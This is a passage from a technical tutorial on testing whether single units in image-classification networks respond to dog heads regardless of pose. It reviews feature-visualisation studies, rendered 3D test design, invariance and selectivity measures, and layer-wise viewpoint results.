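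The opposite result is also inconclusive. If the optimised image shows a single frontal head, the unit may still respond well to profiles, because the optimisation may have settled on the view with the highest activation. Several runs with the diversity term make it less likely that such a view is missed, but don't rule it out.

Optimised images are better at separating features that always occur together in photographs. For example, the photographs that activated unit 4b:409 could not rule out a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. Olah used the optimised image to argue against both. That image shows that the snout, eyes and fur each add to the activation, but it doesn't show that the unit needs all of them. Covering the eyes in ordinary photographs and measuring the drop in activation would show how much the unit depends on them.

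### Optimised images inside the network

This reasoning assumes that an optimised image activates a unit in much the same way as a photograph does. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested that assumption on the units in InceptionV1's final layer. Each of these units stands for one ImageNet class, so it was clear what each was supposed to detect.

For each class, they ran optimised images and real photographs through the network and compared the activations layer by layer. They measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is high when a layer's activations have a similar order, from weakest to strongest, for both images. They rescaled it so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

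The score stayed close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, where an optimised image for "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of pizza. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images. They recommended using visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods.

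Mixed4c is roughly two-thirds of the way through InceptionV1's twelve main layers, so the low scores probably extend to the layers with dog-head units. But the scores are weaker evidence against optimised images of those units than they seem. The images tested were optimised for classes, and an image for a unit in mixed4b passes through fewer layers where something could go wrong. The correlation also covers everything in a layer, including responses to lawns, sofas and natural lighting, which a good optimised image should leave out. A fairer check for a dog-head unit would compare only the units in the layer below that have large weights into it.

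The paper also proves a theorem about what one can learn from a function's maximum. In it, *f* is a unit's activation for any possible image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The theorem assumes the best case for feature visualisation, in which the method finds the true highest and lowest points. The user therefore knows two images and their activations, and may use any rule to predict *f* for every other image.

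A user can always guess the midpoint between the maximum and minimum activations, which is wrong by at most (maximum − minimum) / 2. According to the theorem, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any *f*, there is another function *f′* with the same two images and the same two activations, on which the rule is wrong by at least that amount for some image. According to a second theorem, the user also cannot reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

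These results depend on what the user already knows about *f*. They hold if *f* could be any function, any neural network, or any network trained in the usual way to minimise its errors. They also hold if the user knows that *f* is monotonic or consists of linear pieces, as a ReLU network does. The user can predict *f* exactly if it is constant or a straight-line function of a single number. If *f* changes slowly enough, and the user knows how slowly, it is at least possible to tell which end of the range its value for a new image is closer to.

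An optimised image alone cannot show how well a unit tolerates changes in pose. Two units could have the same frontal dog head as their strongest image, with the same activation, while one responds to profiles at 80% of its maximum and the other at 10%. However, the theorem doesn't show how often optimised images mislead people about real photographs, because it concerns guarantees over all possible inputs, nearly all of which look like static, and *f′* can be as contrived as the proof requires.

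Geirhos and colleagues also showed that anyone who can alter a network can make its optimised images show almost anything while barely affecting its behaviour on photographs.

### How much the images help people

Several experiments have tested whether optimised images help people predict how a unit will respond. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), participants saw nine images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activated it least. These reference images were either all photographs or all optimised. Participants then had to say which of two new photographs activated the channel strongly. One came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom, to make the task as easy as possible.

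In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested whether people could tell how covering part of an image affects a unit's activation. They made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated the unit and covered part of each with a 90×90-pixel square. In one copy, the square was where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. After looking at nine reference images, participants chose the copy they thought still activated the unit more. If optimised images isolate the cause of a response, they should be especially helpful in this task.

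In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the first task again with 767 units from nine networks. They collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. The table compares participants' accuracy with each kind of reference image. Guessing would give 50%.

| Experiment | Networks | Photographs | Optimised images | No reference images |
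|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, 10 people | InceptionV1 | 92% | 82% | Close to 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, 23 other people | InceptionV1 | 91% | 72% | Not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, 323 crowd workers | InceptionV1 | 66–67% | 67% | 60% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023 | Nine, including InceptionV1 | About 80% | Lower wherever tested | Not tested |

Optimised images help, but photographs help at least as much in every experiment. In the first, people were also more confident with photographs and answered nearly four seconds faster. Neither experience with neural networks nor choosing channels that looked especially interpretable made a significant difference. The researchers noticed that the easy channels tended to show clear object parts or shapes, which is mildly encouraging for studying head detectors.

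Photographs may have had an unfair advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that the goal is to understand how units behave on natural images. That is surely the right goal for studying pose invariance, because a unit that responds to real dogs from every side is a pose-invariant detector regardless of how it responds to synthetic patterns.

The covering experiment is stronger evidence against the claim that visualisations reveal causes. Without reference images, people could reach 63% accuracy by choosing the copy that hid less of the main object, and the optimised images improved on this only a little. Two of the researchers, who had designed the task, did barely better than the crowd workers. But the square had a fixed size and could not cover a part precisely, and the units were a random sample from many layers. Accuracy varied a lot between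 units and tended to be higher when covering the important region made more difference to the unit's activation, so a good dog-head unit should be one of the easier cases.

The most worrying result for pose comes from the 2023 study, in which Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the networks with slightly less extreme test images. The activating image was now at about the 99th percentile of the unit's range. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to chance with optimised images. Units that were easy to interpret at the extremes were not necessarily easy to interpret with the less extreme images. If a unit responds most strongly to frontal heads and its responses to profiles are around the 99th percentile, people who have studied only the extremes may be unable to predict its response to profiles.

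Newer networks were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and some were harder. The researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. This is affordable for one network, but it would only score how predictable each unit seems to people and would not produce tested labels.

Supporters of feature visualisation can reply that it was never meant to be used alone. *Feature Visualization* had already said that by itself the method "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding". Before these experiments, Olah and colleagues had described different purposes for optimised images and photographs. The optimised image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there to raise the activation, while the photographs show what the unit does in practice and whether something else also activates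 it.

The 2021 experiment tested one version of this combination. Participants who saw five photographs and four optimised images did no better than those who saw only one kind. That is a real problem for the idea that simply looking at both improves people's understanding of causes. But participants typically spent four to nine seconds on each choice. A researcher can work more slowly, forming a guess from the optimised images and checking it against photographs, as with the fur unit 4a:143. The experiments don't measure that kind of work, so the reply is reasonable only as a defence of careful investigation.

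### Matching real activations

Several of these problems come from maximising a unit's activation, which newer methods try to avoid. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead adjusts an image until the distribution of its activations in selected layers matches that of real reference images. For a unit inside the network, the references are photograph patches that strongly activate it.

To compare the distributions, the program sorts each channel's activations for the image and for the references, then reduces the differences between the two lists. This discourages repetition, because an image with fifty dog eyes would have far too many high values in an eye channel. For inner units, VITAL also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target unit. Without the weights, grass could appear in an image for an animal's ear because the two often occur together.

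The resulting class images are much easier to recognise. Görgün and colleagues tested them with CLIP, a separate model that matches images to text. For a ResNet50, CLIP ranked the correct class first for 67% of VITAL's images, compared with 7% for the standard method from *Feature Visualization* and 69% for real photographs. In a study with 58 people, VITAL's images also received better ratings for both class units and inner units.

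For inner units, though, participants rated how well each optimised image matched photographs that strongly activated the unit. VITAL uses photographs of that kind to make its images, so a good match is partly a result of the method. The ratings don't show that people could predict the unit's response to new images.

The same dependence limits what VITAL can show about pose. If the reference patches all show frontal heads, the generated image should also show one, even if the unit responds just as well to profiles. Sorting also discards the position of each activation, and Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL struggles with complex spatial arrangements. A tester could avoid the first problem by making separate images from frontal and profile patches, but would first have to find the profile patches. VITAL is therefore probably more useful for presenting what the photographs show than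 for checking it independently.

### Searching for images that leave the response unchanged

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, asked a question much closer to invariance. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, starts from an image *x₀* that activates a unit strongly, and looks for an image *x* that is as different as possible while the unit's response stays the same. Writing *u* for the unit's activation and *h* for the pixels, or for all the activations in some earlier layer, the two goals are:

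stretch: make the distance between h(x) and h(x₀) as large as possible

squeeze: make |u(x) − u(x₀)| as small as possible

A generator turns lists of 4,096 numbers into images. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the lists whose images do best on the two goals, varies them and repeats the process. The algorithm needs only activations, not gradients, so the method could also work on neurons in a brain.

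The researchers mainly tested it on class units in ResNet50. One experiment used 77 units from a version trained to resist small adversarial changes, and measured the stretch in pixels. The images ended up further from their starting points than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other, while the units' activation fell by 34% on average. "Unchanged" is therefore a loose description, although such a response would still pass a test that requires half of the maximum.

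The kind of change depended on where they measured the stretch. In pixels, it mainly altered brightness and contrast. In a middle layer, it altered texture and colour. In a late layer, it tended to produce new viewpoints or several copies of the object. A separate classifier could tell the three groups of images apart, so the differences are real, but they judged by eye that the late group showed changes in viewpoint.

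Tausani and colleagues also asked 25 people to identify the objects in such images from twelve options. Images from the adversarially trained network were easier to recognise overall, but they became harder to recognise when the stretch was in a later layer, while images from the standard network became easier. This helps when studying pose in a standard network, because the late layers produce both the changes in viewpoint and the more recognisable images.

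For a dog-head unit in mixed4b, the natural choice would be to stretch the activations in mixed4a. This would be a new use of the method, because the researchers tested units in intermediate layers only with the stretch measured in pixels. If it produced turned heads that kept the unit's activation high, that would be fairly direct evidence of tolerance to pose, which an image of the unit's maximum cannot provide. If it produced none, the generator might be bad at profiles, or changing the fur colour might have been an easier way to increase the distance. Even a successful search doesn't control the angle, so someone would still have to judge by eye how far each head had turned.

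## How to test a unit with rendered 3D objects

With a 3D model, a tester can turn a dog's head to an exact angle without changing the breed, the lighting or the background. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues proposed generating images of dog heads this way but gave no measurements. The best precedent is the work on curve units, in which the researchers drew their own test images.

### Drawn curves

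Photographs contain almost every imaginable curve, but the curves aren't labelled by angle or radius. To test unit 3b:379, researchers therefore wrote a program that drew curves of varying orientation and curvature and plotted the unit's activation as a heatmap. Curves like the one in the unit's optimised image activated it most, up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. The researchers also drew sharp corners, in case the unit responded to any shape with the right orientation. Corners activated it less, and rounding them increased the activation.

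Surprisingly, the heatmap also showed that barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations. A dog-head unit may well be just as sensitive, so a single render at 60° could land on an unrepresentative peak or dip. Averaging several renders within a degree or two of each angle reduces this risk. The figure of 24 standard deviations also shows that a clean artificial image can activate a unit far more than ordinary photographs do.

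To measure joint tuning, the researchers rotated photographs and recorded all the curve units at once. Each unit's tuning curve peaked around its preferred orientation. For heads, the tester would rotate the 3D model instead and plot the candidate's responses alongside those of the suspected left-facing and right-facing units. If the candidate's curve also has a single peak around one pose, it is another single-pose unit.

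### Making the renders

The numbers below are reasonable starting points rather than established standards.

1. **Collect about ten dog-head models** of different breeds, with realistic fur and eyes. Aubry and Russell (2015), in *Understanding deep features with computer-generated imagery*, had between 191 and 1,261 models for each of five kinds of object, including chairs and cars.
2. **Align the models** so that they all face the camera at 0°. Aubry and Russell did this by hand. If some models are 30° out, the average tuning curve will look flatter or wider than it should.
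3. **Choose the angles.** Azimuth is the turn to the left or right, and elevation is the height of the camera above or below the head. Aubry and Russell used 36 azimuths at a fixed elevation of 10°. Twelve azimuths at three elevations would cover more kinds of view with the same number of images.
4. **Set the distance** so that the head is about as large as in the photographs that activate the unit, then add a second, smaller size.
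5. **Use at least three light directions.** Elumalai, Bashiri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, tested a computer model of a neuron from V4, a visual area of the monkey brain. It tolerated moderate turns of a 3D shape, but its response depended strongly on where the light came from.
6. **Use the same five or so backgrounds at every angle**, including plain grey and some photographs without animals. If the backgrounds differ between angles, they can create a tuning curve by themselves.
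7. **Record the highest activation among the grid positions that lie on the head.** The renderer knows which pixels belong to the head, so nobody has to outline it.

Rendering ten 3D models in every combination of twelve azimuths, three elevations, two sizes, three lights and five backgrounds produces 10,800 images. The network can process these quickly, and most of the work is finding and preparing the 3D models.

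The choice of position in the last step strongly affects the result. A mixed4 layer has 14 × 14 = 196 positions. If the unit has an activation of 100 at one position and zero elsewhere, the average over the grid is only about 0.5. A larger head would also raise the average by covering more positions, even if it were no easier to recognise. Taking the maximum over the whole grid avoids these problems but may pick up a response to the background.

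The tuning curve, which plots activation against azimuth, should have a thin line for each 3D model and a thick line for the mean. If five dog breeds activate the unit only from the left and five others only from the right, the mean could look flat even though no single breed activates it from both sides.

### Measures of invariance

The simplest measure is the relative response. Writing *v* for the viewpoint:

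relative response at v = mean activation at v / highest mean activation at any viewpoint

The share of viewpoints with a relative response above 0.5 then summarises the curve in one number. It should be reported with the highest mean activation and the activation that the unit exceeds on only 1% of photographs. A unit whose activation stays between 3 and 4 for every rendered head has a flat curve, but if it reaches 300 on photographs of real dogs, the renders have barely activated it.

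Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, built such a threshold into their score. They counted a unit as firing if its activation passed a level that it reached on 1% of random inputs, then started from inputs that activated it almost maximally and transformed them:

score = share of transformed inputs on which it fires / share of random inputs on which it fires

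With the denominator at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100. The threshold prevents a unit from scoring well simply by being active all the time. But a unit that detects fur could still score 100 on rotating dog heads, because fur is visible in every view of the head and absent from most random images.

One test for 3D rotation used video at sixty frames per second and compared each frame with those up to five frames before and after it. Five frames last a twelfth of a second, and an object turns very little in that time. The test also started near the unit's maximum response, so a unit for left-facing heads would be tested mainly on left-facing heads. To support a claim about all poses up to 90°, the tester has to include all of them, wherever the unit responds most.

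Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, objected that nothing justified the choice of 1%, and that "firing" is a less useful idea for modern networks than for biological neurons. Their own measure needs no threshold. Applied to rendered heads, it starts from a table of activations with one row per model and one column per viewpoint:

normalised variance = average variance along the rows / average variance down the columns

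The numerator measures how much the activation changes when a head turns, and the denominator measures how much it changes when one head replaces another. The ratio is 0 for perfect invariance, and Quiroga and colleagues regard anything below 1 as approximate invariance. They tested the measure on rotated, shifted and resized flat images, but the calculation is the same for 3D turns.

### Splitting the variance

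Aubry and Russell used a related method that separates viewpoint from "style", meaning the differences between individual models. They applied it to whole layers. For one unit, with *s* for the model and *m* for the mean of all activations, it works like this:

a(v, s) = m + V(v) + S(s) + R(v, s)

V(v) = mean activation at viewpoint v over all models − m

S(s) = mean activation for model s over all viewpoints − m

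*R* is whatever remains. If every model appears at every viewpoint, the three parts are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

variance of a = variance of V + variance of S + variance of R

Dividing each term by the total gives the shares for viewpoint, style and remainder. A large remainder means the effect of turning the head depends on which head it is. This would happen if the unit responded to spaniels only from the side, where the ears show, and to pugs only from the front.

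A small viewpoint share is consistent with invariance, but the share also depends on how much the models differ in style. Even a tiny effect of pose will make up most of the total variance if the ten models are nearly identical, while a substantial effect can look negligible if the models differ greatly and some barely activate the unit. A report therefore has to include the tuning curve along with the percentages.

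### Measures of selectivity

The measures above don't test whether the unit can tell a dog's head from similar things. For that, the tester needs distractors, which are other objects rendered in the same way. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, used two measures to compare a unit's activations on images of a concept with its activations on control images:

AUC = share of concept–control pairs in which the concept image has the higher activation

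mean activation difference = (mean for the concept − mean for the controls) / standard deviation of the controls

An AUC of 1 means that every concept image scores higher than every control image, and 0.5 is chance. Zaigrajew and colleagues noticed that AUC often reaches its maximum, where it can't distinguish a good label from a slightly better one. Cat heads and furry cushions are therefore much better distractors for a dog-head unit than mugs and bicycles.

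### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a tester renders dog heads at 12 azimuths, 30° apart, and records three units. Unit A is a pose-invariant dog-head detector, unit B detects only left-facing profiles, and unit C detects fur. The numbers are invented. Negative angles are turns to the left, and 180° is the back of the head. The dog-head rows give the mean activation over three 3D models. The distractor rows give the highest mean at any angle, which makes the comparison strict.

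| Render | A: invariant | B: left profile | C: fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog head, −150° | 35 | 20 | 98 |
| Dog head, −120° | 60 | 70 | 94 |
| Dog head, −90° | 82 | 100 | 88 |
| Dog head, −60° | 90 | 80 | 84 |
| Dog head, −30° | 96 | 30 | 80 |
| Dog head, 0° | 100 | 6 | 78 |
| Dog head, 30° | 96 | 2 | 80 |
| Dog head, 60° | 90 | 1 | 84 |
| Dog head, 90° | 82 | 3 | 88 |
| Dog head, 120° | 60 | 2 | 94 |
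| Dog head, 150° | 35 | 1 | 98 |
| Dog head, 180° | 20 | 4 | 100 |
| Cat head | 35 | 40 | 90 |
| Dog paw | 5 | 4 | 86 |
| Furry cushion | 8 | 5 | 97 |
| Mug | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The variance measures also need the separate models. Suppose that, for every unit and at every angle, one model's activations are 20% below the mean, another's equal the mean, and a third's are 20% above it. The claim covers heads turned up to 90° either way, so all the measures except the first use only the seven angles in that range.

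| Measure | A: invariant | B: left profile | C: fur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all 12 angles above half maximum | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| Share of the 7 claimed angles above half maximum | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| Viewpoint share of variance | 16% | 96% | 7% |
| Normalised variance | 0.15 | 17.8 | 0.06 |
| AUC against the distractors | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Mean activation difference | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

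The invariance measures are enough to rule out unit B. But unit C, the fur unit, scores as high as the real detector or higher, because fur covers a dog's head on all sides and the back has more of it than the face. Only the distractors show that unit C isn't a dog-head detector.

AUC alone happens to rank the three units correctly here, but it isn't enough either. If unit A's activation for right-facing profiles fell from 82 to 36, it would still exceed the cat head's 35, so the unit's AUC would stay at 1.00 even though it failed the half-maximum test. The share of claimed angles above half maximum and the separation from hard distractors are therefore the two results to report first.

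The range of angles also strongly affects the viewpoint share. Unit A's share rises from 16% to 82% when all twelve angles are included, mostly because the back of the head activates it so weakly. Reporting only the 82% figure would make a good detector look like a failure.

### Controls

The remaining alternatives need images that change one thing at a time.

| Control | Images | Expected for a dog-head unit |
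|---|---|---|
| Head removed | A dog with a furry ball in place of its head | The activation nearly disappears |
| Head alone | A head without a body or collar, on plain grey | The activation stays high |
| Head scrambled | A head with its eyes, ears and snout in the wrong places | The activation falls clearly |
| Mirror image | Each image flipped from left to right | The activation hardly changes |
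| Other animals | Heads of cats, foxes and sheep at the same angles | The activation is lower at every angle |
| Matched photographs | Real dog heads sorted by angle | The tuning curve has a similar shape |

Replacing the dog's head with a furry ball is better than leaving a bare neck because it keeps the amount of fur roughly constant. If the unit still activates, it is responding to fur, to the body or to the general outline of a dog. Rendering the head on its own tests whether the unit also needs a body or a collar.

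Scrambling tests whether the unit needs the parts in the right arrangement or only needs them to be present. With a 3D model, the tester can move the eyes and snout over the surface of the head, which avoids the false edges that appear when someone cuts up a photograph and shuffles the pieces. The tester should still check that the moved parts stay visible from each angle, because otherwise a drop in activation might only mean that the snout is hidden behind the head.

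Flipping a render adds little if the head is symmetrical, because a flipped head at 60° is nearly the same as the head at −60°. Flipping a photograph is far more useful because it turns a left-facing dog into a right-facing one with the same breed, fur and lawn, with no extra work. Responding equally to a photograph and its flip doesn't establish pose invariance, though. Aubry and Russell found that AlexNet's layer fc6 largely ignored left–right flips, and a unit could respond equally to both profiles of a face but not at all to the front.

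Other animals used for comparison should be shown from the same angles as the dog. A fox in profile may be harder to distinguish from a dog in profile than a fox facing the camera would be. The tester should decide beforehand whether responses to wolves and foxes count as errors.

Matched photographs are most useful when their results differ from those of the renders. Aubry and Russell repeated their analysis on ETH-80, which has real photographs of ten objects in each of eight categories, taken from 41 viewpoints. The pattern across layers was the same but less obvious. For dog heads, someone who can't see the activations should sort the photographs into bands such as "facing left, 45° to 75°". If the unit responds to right-facing profiles in the photographs but not in the renders, the renders are probably at fault.

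### When the renders mislead

A rendered head can differ from anything in the training data. Elumalai and colleagues found that their 3D shapes activated the model neurons less than images optimised pixel by pixel, and attributed this to the missing surface texture. A smooth grey dog head may also activate a unit weakly, especially if the network relies on fur. If the activation is low at every angle, the tester needs better 3D models before concluding anything about the unit's invariance.

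People seldom photograph a dog's head from directly below or upside down, so the network had little training on those views. A weak response to them limits the unit's invariance but hardly matters for ordinary images. It is fairest to report common and rare poses separately, because averaging over every possible camera position would give a view from under the chin as much weight as a view from the front.

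Using too few 3D models is a more common weakness, because it is easy to render many images of each one. A thousand renders of one labrador provide evidence only about that labrador. Its ears might happen to look like another animal's from the left, or its snout might disappear against its chest from the front. Any estimate of uncertainty should therefore treat the 3D models, not the images, as the independent cases. With a single model, the style variance is zero by definition, and the variance formula can't separate a general effect of pose from a quirk of that head.

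Backgrounds can also activate a unit. Aubry and Russell gave AlexNet images of a coloured square on a coloured background and varied both colours. In layer fc7, the background colour explained 40% of the variance and the square's colour 19%. With rendered objects such as cars and chairs, the background explained only 14% in the same layer when they varied it together with the object's style. That is still enough to distort a tuning curve if the backgrounds change with the angle. Rendering each background once without a head shows how much it activates the unit by itself.

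### Generated and edited images

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested units with images generated from written descriptions. The generators produce convincing fur, lighting and gardens without 3D models. Networks might react oddly to such images, so Kopf and colleagues checked four networks, including GoogLeNet, using 50 generated images for each of 50 classes. The class units responded only slightly more to the generated images than to real photographs. This is reassuring, although a class unit in the final layer could respond normally even if some units in the middle layers did not.

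Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used generated images to check proposed labels. Their activation rate has almost the same threshold as the score from 2009:

activation rate = share of generated images whose activation is in the unit's top 1% for real images

One unit in a ResNet-18 had two plausible labels, both based on photographs that activated it strongly. Of the images generated for "small round beards", 26% passed the threshold, compared with 98% for "curly dense coat". For a dog-head unit, the tester could calculate this percentage separately for each pose, such as "a dog's head in left profile".

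On a ResNet-50, the average activation rate was 86% for Ji and colleagues' labels and 58% for CLIP-Dissect's. But Ji and colleagues discarded labels with below-average rates and recalculated the average from the rest, which would raise almost any method's score. Without this step their average was 73%, still higher than CLIP-Dissect's. With the full method, the rate was 75% for a network trained on aerial images and 84% for one trained on ordinary scenes. The generated pictures looked quite different from real aerial views. Generators will probably have similar trouble with a dog's head seen from an unusual angle, so they don't solve the problem of rare poses.

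The bigger difficulty is that text prompts control pose only loosely. A prompt for a head turned 60° may produce one turned 40°, and the breed and background will usually change along with the angle. The experimenter would have to measure the angle in each image. Renders are still better for measuring an exact tuning curve, but generated images are useful for checking whether the result holds for more realistic pictures.

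Editing an existing picture keeps more of it constant. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object named by a unit's label while leaving the rest of the scene alone. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the corresponding unit's activation almost to zero. But sometimes the editing model failed to remove the object or left visible flaws. It was then unclear whether the label or the edit was at fault, which isn't a problem when removing a head from a 3D scene.

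They also tried finding labels with a different generator. These labels scored lower than the original ones on a benchmark whose images came from the original generator, but the two sets did equally well on a test without generated images. A tester who finds a label with one generator should therefore check it with another, or with photographs.

Searching for the best image creates a further bias, because almost any image will produce a stronger response if many versions of it are tried. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes tests on computer models of monkey neurons in which the researchers rotated and repositioned each generated image to find its strongest response, then ranked that response against 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. To control for the bias, they gave randomly chosen photographs the same treatment. Similarly, someone testing a dog-head unit who generates fifty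 left profiles and keeps the best should also generate fifty cats and keep the best.

AI agents can now run such experiments. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an agent called MAIA looks at photographs that activate a unit, generates or edits images, reads the unit's activations and revises its label, for up to 25 rounds. Its instructions recommend small experiments with one to three prompts or edits at a time. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a similar agent that can edit an image to change a single property. Both are better suited to finding a label than to measuring invariance, which requires testing every head and every distractor at the same set of angles. An agent could do this too, but only if explicitly asked.

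## What tests across viewpoints have found

Researchers have mostly tested whole layers for tolerance to pose, and only occasionally single units. The layer results still help someone testing one unit, because they show at what depth this tolerance usually appears.

Several of the studies used AlexNet, whose last layer with a spatial grid is pool5. Two fully connected layers, fc6 and fc7, follow it, and every unit in them takes input from all channels at all positions. The next layer, fc8, holds the scores for the 1,000 classes.

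### Where view information goes

Aubry and Russell applied their variance split to pool5, fc6 and fc7. Their viewpoint figure averages the results of separate experiments in which they rotated, shifted and resized rendered objects. They also varied the colour of objects seen from the front. The last row of the table comes from the ETH-80 photographs.

| Share of variance in AlexNet | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
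|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint, renders | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Style, same renders | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| Remainder, same renders | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |
| Object colour, separate renders | 23.2% | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| Turning only, real photographs | 35.4% | 30.2% | 29.5% |

Viewpoint's share of the variance fell by about two-fifths between pool5 and fc7, while colour's share stayed flat. In a network trained on scenes, colour's share rose from 23.4% to 34.9%. Later layers therefore don't lose every kind of variation equally. But the shares add up to 100%, so some of the fall in viewpoint may only reflect the growth in style. Turning explained far more of the variance in the photographs than viewpoint did in the renders, probably because ETH-80 has fewer objects to differ in style.

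Aubry and Russell tested how much pose information survives by matching each of 1,000 photographs of chairs to the rendered chair with the most similar activations. The match faced within 20° of the right direction for 60% of the photographs with pool5, 39% with fc6 and 26% with fc7. Guessing the horizontal angle at random would succeed about 11% of the time if chairs faced every direction equally often, so even fc7 probably retains some information about pose.

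Bakry, Elhoseiny and colleagues (2015), in *Digging Deep into the Layers of CNNs*, asked how a network's layers change the curved sheets of views that DiCarlo and Cox described. A layer could squash all the views of an object into one point, which would make the layer invariant but destroy the pose information. Or it could keep the views apart and only move the sheets of different objects away from each other.

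One study tested AlexNet on images of tabletop objects on a turntable, excluding objects such as plain balls, whose poses look identical. For each layer, the researchers trained one model to predict the category from the activations and another to predict the pose, then tested both on new objects at a new camera height. Category accuracy rose through the layers to roughly 90% at fc6. Pose accuracy was highest in the middle convolutional layers but was still about 63% at fc6 and fc7. The activations for different views of each object moved close together only at fc8.

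That collapse was incomplete on Pascal3D+, a dataset of ordinary photographs with pose labels, where pose accuracy fell only from 49.7% at fc6 to 45.4% at fc8. When Bakry and colleagues retrained the network on the turntable categories alone, pose became harder to predict at fc8 but slightly easier at pool5, fc6 and fc7. Training a network to classify objects regardless of pose evidently doesn't remove pose information from its earlier layers.

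None of this rules out pose-invariant units. A layer could contain an invariant dog-head unit alongside units for left-facing and right-facing heads, and a model trained on the whole layer would predict the pose from the pose-specific units.

### A turning mug

For *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) filmed themselves handling toys and household objects, using cameras worn like glasses. In one 20-second clip, a mug makes two full turns about its vertical axis. They showed this clip to Inception-v3, a successor of InceptionV1, and recorded the activation of each of the 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer.

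To sort the neurons, they used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a signal repeats at each frequency. They chose the frequency of four cycles per clip, or two per turn, and found four types of neuron:

- Some fired when the handle was visible at the side.
- Some fired when the handle was in front of the mug's body or behind it.
- Some fired throughout the clip.
- Some never fired.

The sort ranks neurons by how closely their responses follow a rhythm of two cycles per turn. The handle sticks out once to the left and once to the right in each turn, so a neuron that follows this rhythm closely responds to both sides. A neuron for left-pointing handles alone would fire once per turn and rank lower. The handle neurons are therefore neither invariant nor tuned to a single pose, because they respond alike to left and right but differently to the side and front views.

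Wang and colleagues then removed neurons by setting them to zero and measured the network's score for "mug" on ImageNet photographs. Removing the most strongly cycling neurons first lowered the score much faster than removing neurons at random, and the score stopped falling after about 700. Removing roughly the top 20 lowered the network's confidence in "mug" and slightly raised its confidence in "cup", which fits the idea that most of them signal a handle. Removing one or a few neurons left much of the "mug" score intact.

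The neurons that fired throughout are the closest thing in this study to pose-invariant detectors, but the evidence for them is weak. The detailed sorting used only one mug, and a hand held it the whole time, so a neuron that responds to hands would also fire throughout.

### Units that respond alike to left and right

Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, studied this tolerance to left and right in much more detail. They rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories, including faces, animals, chairs and cars. Each object appeared in nine views, from left to right profile in 22.5° steps, which gave 2,025 images. The images were grey on a plain background, with brightness and contrast equalised.

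For each object and layer, they compared the activations for every pair of views, *j* and *k*, numbered from left to right:

D[j, k] = 1 − correlation between the activations for views j and k

index = correlation between D[j, k] and D[j, 10 − k]

View 10 − *k* is the mirror image of view *k*. If the layer responds alike to mirrored views, its responses to both are equally far from its response to any third view, and the index is high. A layer full of perfect pose-invariant detectors would score near zero, because its responses to different views would differ only by noise. A high index therefore means that the layer still distinguishes the front from the side.

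In AlexNet, the index for faces, animals, chairs, aeroplanes and tools stayed below 0.1 throughout the convolutional layers and jumped above 0.6 at fc6. These objects have one plane of symmetry, between their left and right halves. Cars and boats also look roughly the same from front and back, and their index was high from the first layer. Fruits and flowers, which have no clear symmetry plane, had a low index in every layer. The jump at fc6 did not occur in an untrained AlexNet.

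ResNet50, VGG16, ConvNeXt (a more recent convolutional network) and several others also reached their highest index at a fully connected or average-pooling layer, but a vision transformer did not show the pattern.

### Why mirrored views become alike

Farzmahdi and colleagues explained the jump in two steps. Training first makes the convolutional maps approximately equivariant to reflection, so that flipping the image flips each channel's map of activations. A later layer then pools over positions, which discards the difference between a map and its flipped version. Writing *g* for the flip, *f* for the convolutional layers and *h* for an average or maximum over positions:

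h(f(g·x)) = h(g·f(x)) = h(f(x))

The first equality holds because the maps are equivariant, and the second because an average doesn't depend on where the values are. The researchers also replaced fc6 with a plain average over each pool5 channel and got nearly the same index, so the jump doesn't require specially learned weights.

They also measured the equivariance directly. Through AlexNet's convolutional layers, it grew most for left–right flips, less for upside-down flips and least for 90° rotations. The same growth appeared with ordinary photographs, so the symmetrical renders didn't cause it.

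To find out what in the training causes this, they trained four copies of one network on different data and tested each on the rendered objects.

| Training data | Are mirror images in the same class? | Mirror-symmetric response to faces |
|---|---|---|
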